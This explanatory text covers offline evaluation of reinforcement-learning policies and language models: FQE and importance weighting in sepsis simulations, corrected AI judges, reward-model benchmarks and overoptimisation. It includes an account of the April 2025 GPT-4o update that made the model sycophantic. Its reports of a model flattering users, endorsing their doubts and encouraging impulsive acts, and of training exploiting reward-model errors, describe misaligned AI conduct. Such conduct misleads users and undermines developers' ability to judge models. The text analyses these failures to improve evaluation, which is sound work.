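Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used a simulator of sepsis patients with eight possible combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. They trained 96 policies on 10,000 simulated patients with a form of Q-learning, varying the network's size, the learning rate and the length of training. They then ranked the policies using records of 10,000 other patients and compared each ranking with the policies' true values using rank correlation, where 1 means the two orderings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated.

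| Method of estimating value | Rank correlation with true value |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Learned model of patients | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 0.64 |
| The learner's own value estimates | below 0.3 |

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) trains a new value network for each candidate policy π, with the target

$$y=r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')$$

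Unlike Q-learning, FQE does not take the maximum over next actions, so it doesn't favor overestimated ones. It is also run on records held out from training. In the three-treatment example, the survival rate among four new patients on C would average 45%, which is the true rate. Held-out records can't be used to estimate the survival rate for treatment D, because they contain no patients on D either.

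The learner's own estimates ranked the policies worst, which makes sense because each policy had been trained to maximise those estimates.

FQE is slow because each candidate policy needs its own series of networks. Tang and Wiens therefore used importance sampling to pick 24 promising policies and ran FQE only on those. The policy they ended up with was about as good as the one selected by running FQE on all 96, and sometimes better. All the methods usually ranked a nearly optimal policy in the top five, even when the policy ranked first was poor. Offline estimates may therefore be more useful for shortlisting policies for live tests than for choosing a single policy.

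These were favourable conditions. The simulated doctors chose treatments at random, so the records covered every treatment well, and no hidden factor influenced their choices. When the validation records came from a nearly optimal policy that acted at random 10% of the time, the selected policies were slightly worse.

### Coverage matters more than the method

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) tested six types of estimator on two collections of simulated control tasks. In the first, the data came from agents at many stages of training, and the candidate policies had learned from the same data. In the second, some data came from narrow sources such as human demonstrations, and most candidates had learned from other data, so they often acted unlike the data used to evaluate them. The average rank correlation between estimated and actual performance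 was 0.69 in the first collection and 0.25 in the second. The tasks also differed, so the mismatch between the candidates and the data may not explain the whole gap.

No estimator was reliable in every case. FQE and learned simulators did best where coverage was good. In the other collection, importance sampling ranked policies better than FQE did, but FQE had smaller errors and was better for selecting a single policy. When one version of FQE failed, it severely overestimated the value of poor policies.

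Other results for FQE are worse. In *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021), FQE's estimates for 20 policies per task had an average correlation of 0.01 with the policies' actual rewards. Extra penalty terms raised the correlation to 0.37. *NeoRL* (2021) reports that FQE's estimates tended to explode to very large values. On one walking task with low-quality data, the policy that FQE rated highest scored 0.06, while a policy chosen at random would have scored 0.32 on average. An estimator that extrapolates can make the same mistake as the learner it is used to check.

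### Why importance weights fail on long answers

Importance weighting does not extrapolate, but it becomes unreliable when a response has many tokens. A 200-token response gets a weight of about 17,000 if the new model makes each token 5% more likely, and about 0.00004 if it makes each token 5% less likely. One response could therefore count about 500 million times as much as another.

Real responses are less extreme, because some tokens become more likely and others less likely. Suppose that at every position the old model chose evenly between two tokens, and the new model chooses one of them 60% of the time. The two tokens' ratios are then 1.2 and 0.8, and the average squared ratio is 1.04. Over T tokens the average squared weight is 1.04^T, so n records are equivalent to about n/1.04^T equally weighted ones.

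| Length of response | Approximate effective sample size from 5,000 records |
|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 2,300 |
| 100 tokens | 99 |
| 200 tokens | 2 |

At 200 tokens, a typical logged response has a weight of only about 0.02. Most samples of a few thousand records contain none of the rare responses with very large weights, so the estimate is usually far too low, though occasionally it is far too high.

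Developers can avoid extreme importance weights by evaluating smaller decisions. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) treats a chatbot's choice of tool and style as the action, rather than its whole text. At most 0.29% of the weights exceeded the cap of 50. But the pilot had only 23 sessions, and this kind of evaluation cannot show whether the text was good advice.

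### A healthy sample size with useless weights

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested importance weighting on whole answers to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They compared five systems, including a copy of the one that had produced the log and one that was deliberately unhelpful. They treated GPT-5's scores as correct and used a judge that cost a sixteenth as much to score every answer. The table shows how often each method ranked two systems correctly.

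| Method | Correct order |
|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 38% |
| Importance sampling with smoothed weights | 47% |
| Fresh answers, scored by the corrected cheap judge | 94% |
| Fresh answers combined with weighted logs | 94% |

Smoothing raised the effective sample size from less than 1% of the records to more than 80%, but ranking accuracy stayed close to the 50% that guessing would give. Smoothing makes the weights more equal, as capping them did in the sepsis study of covariate balance, and so moves every estimate towards the unweighted average of the logged data.

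Landesberg and Narayan therefore add a measure of coverage. They take the range of average per-token probabilities spanned by the most likely 90% of the new model's own answers, then calculate the share of logged answers that fall within it. For systems that differed meaningfully from the original, the share was between 19% and 49%. They recommend a share of at least 70% before relying on logged answers, which only near-copies of the original reached.

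They also prove a limit that no weighting can overcome. Suppose the new model gives a certain kind of answer with probability α, but only a share β of the n logged answers are of that kind. If σ is the smallest spread of scores among such answers, the standard error is at least

$$\frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}$$

An imperfect match among those answers raises this minimum further. If α is 0.9 and only one in 1,000 logged answers is of the right kind, 5,000 records contain about five useful ones, and the standard error is at least 0.4σ. A share of 19% alone would only about double the error that fresh answers give. Landesberg and Narayan put the full increase at 24 to 61 times, so most of it must come from the imperfect match.

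Even the copied system, whose weights should all have been 1, had an effective sample size of 26% before smoothing. This means the computed probabilities of the answers were themselves unreliable.

### Fresh answers and a corrected judge

A developer can have a new model answer thousands of prompts without showing the answers to users, but judging them well is expensive. A cheap AI judge can score every answer, but it may be biased. Landesberg and Narayan fit a curve that uses the cheap judge's score and the answer's length to estimate the score a more expensive judge would give. They then check a few of each new system's answers to see whether these estimates are right on average.

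The correction remained valid for the copy, a stronger model and a system with a different prompt. For the unhelpful system, the corrected scores were too high by 0.31 on average, so the method gave no estimate. The 95% confidence intervals from raw scores contained the right value in none of 50 repetitions.

This is strong evidence that fresh answers are better than reweighted old ones. It is weaker evidence about human preferences, because the ground truth came from GPT-5, which may share biases with the cheaper judge.

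Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, reuse old human judgements to correct an AI judge's scores for a new model. Their estimate is

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\text{new answer}_j)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\big(g_i-\hat g_i\big)$$

Here ĝ is the AI judge's score, g_i is a person's judgement of an old answer, and the weights w_i add up to one. An old answer gets more weight if it resembles the new model's answers, as measured by the distance between numerical representations of the texts. The method needs no token probabilities.

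Suppose the AI judge overrates long answers by 0.2 and scores short ones correctly. Long answers make up 20% of the old model's output and 80% of the new model's. If the AI judge gives the new model 0.70, an unweighted correction subtracts 0.04, the judge's average error on the old model's answers. Giving long answers 80% of the weight, to match the new model, subtracts 0.16 and yields the correct value of 0.54.

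The next table shows the average error in estimated win rates on Chatbot Arena data.

| Method | Error for GPT-4 | Error for GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Doubly robust | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Unweighted correction | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Xiang and colleagues' method | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| One large AI judge, no correction | 0.15 | 0.23 |

On another dataset, the method's average error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.10, and the error varied a lot between runs. The proofs assume that the old answers cover the same region of the representation as the new ones and that similar answers have similar judging errors. If the new model writes answers far longer than any that people judged, the method must still give all the weight to old answers, so it extrapolates.

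For agents that take many steps, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes learning a simulator of the environment from logs and running the new agent inside it. This avoids importance weights, but the simulator may be wrong wherever the new agent does something the logs hardly cover. In the sepsis studies, a learned model of patients produced an implausibly high value estimate for a policy for this reason.

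### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Developers also want to know whether a reward model is good enough before they train on it. A typical benchmark measures how often the reward model prefers the better of several answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six subjects, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Most prompts come with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% on those.

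Malik and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts how well reward models work in use. They used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from the same language model. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. They then used 17 reward models to train that language model with PPO. Very poor reward models produced worse language models, but reward models that scored anywhere from about 50 to 69 on the benchmark produced similarly good ones.

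Some high-scoring reward models gave much worse results in PPO. These had started from a different model than the one being trained, or learned from different kinds of prompts. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern. PPO can also shift a model's output much further than choosing among 16 answers does, to answers that the reward model scores less reliably. Malik and colleagues reported the best version saved during each PPO run, so their results would not show whether a model improved and then got worse.

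A reward model can score well on a benchmark and still make a serious mistake. Suppose it ranks 100 answers correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. It is wrong about 99 of the 4,950 pairs, so its accuracy is 98%. But a language model trained to maximise the reward model's score would learn to give the worst answer. An equally accurate reward model that only confused bad answers with one another would do little harm.

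*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes accuracy measures that weight errors by the harm they do in training. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the relationship was still sometimes weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for individual users' preferences, predicted results better than two earlier benchmarks, but its rank correlation was only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results.

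These findings agree with earlier work. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the model trained against it, and warned that accuracy may not reveal overoptimisation. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), how easily a reward model could be exploited mattered more than its benchmark score. Training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model made answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.

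### Why the training reward cannot also be the judge

*R-Align* (2026) compares two AI judges that had similar scores on three benchmarks. Each judge supplied the rewards for training the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, so it did not reveal that one of them was failing. On separate tests of general knowledge, science, programming and following instructions, one model kept improving while the other collapsed.

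Training favours answers that the reward scores too highly, so scoring them again with the same reward cannot reveal the error. In the earlier example, the reward's random errors varied as much as true quality, and an answer that scored four points above average was only two points better. A judge whose errors were unrelated to the reward's would, on average, give the correct gain of two points. If half the variance in the judge's errors came from a source shared with the reward, the judge would give an average gain of three points.

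*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) measures overoptimisation by the gap between the scores from the training reward and a held-out reward model. A small gap is reassuring only if the two models make different mistakes, but earlier ensemble experiments showed that reward models trained on the same comparisons often make the same mistakes. Human ratings have a similar limitation if the developer also trained on them.

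### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

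OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

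Adding user ratings to the reward can favor flattery even when every reward is estimated correctly. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher on the main reward alone, but if user ratings count for 40% of the total, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.76.

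OpenAI's checks before release gave mixed signals:

- Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In small A/B tests, users seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though sycophancy was not on their list of things to test.

OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests used measures such as thumbs ratings and preferences between answers, so they partly repeated a signal the model was trained on. The testers' doubts were more independent of that signal. In its first statement, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

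The case is a poor example of a model exploiting unsupported responses. OpenAI's training method uses fresh responses, and the A/B tests suggest that people did like the new answers at first. The reward therefore probably measured the wrong thing, such as initial approval instead of lasting benefit. Extrapolation may have contributed, for example if the reward overrated flattery more extreme than any that users had rated. OpenAI has not published the comparison of new and logged responses that could show whether it did. Pessimism about unfamiliar answers would not have helped with flattery that users had often rated highly.

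After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat issues such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would give more weight to hands-on testing. It planned to let volunteers test some releases early and give direct feedback. OpenAI's account does not show how well these changes worked.

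### Checks for a language model

Zhao proposes that healthcare studies report simple baselines, the effective sample size, the policy's distance from past practice, and the share of decisions without reliable support. Most of these checks have a counterpart for language models, but the evidence for them varies.

| Check | Evidence from language models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Naive baselines | An audit caught a deliberately unhelpful system | Tested in one study; a baseline that ignores the prompt is only proposed |
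| Effective sample size | Smoothed weights gave a high value and a near-random ranking | Tested; only a low value is informative |
| Departure from the data | Few logged answers resembled the new model's where weighting failed | Tested; no proven safe limit |
| Fresh answers, judged independently | 94% of comparisons in the right order | Tested, mostly with AI judges |
| Silent trial on current users' prompts | None in these studies | Proposed |
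| Staged release | OpenAI's small A/B test missed sycophancy, and full release exposed it within days | In use, without a controlled test |

Collecting fresh answers and judging them independently is the best-supported check, and a basic audit can be small. If a judge's errors on individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.3, then 25 independent judgements give a standard error of 0.06. That is enough to detect a bias of 0.31, like the one for the unhelpful system. Detecting a bias of 0.03 with the same confidence would take about 100 times as many judgements. The developer should deliberately include some answers that are far from the training data, because a random sample may contain few of them.

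A developer can use a measure of departure to decide which changes to inspect, but not to determine whether a change is bad. For example, a correct solution to a mathematics problem that the old model always failed would also look unfamiliar. KL divergence has the same limitation, and in the overoptimisation experiments the divergence at which quality peaked depended on the training method.

Staged release is the only one of these checks that shows how people react over time, but small stages can miss rare failures. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing no example. A trial needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of containing at least one, and someone must then recognise it. Sycophancy was common enough to notice within days, but OpenAI's A/B tests did not measure it. A developer therefore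 has to decide before each stage what to measure and what result would stop the release.
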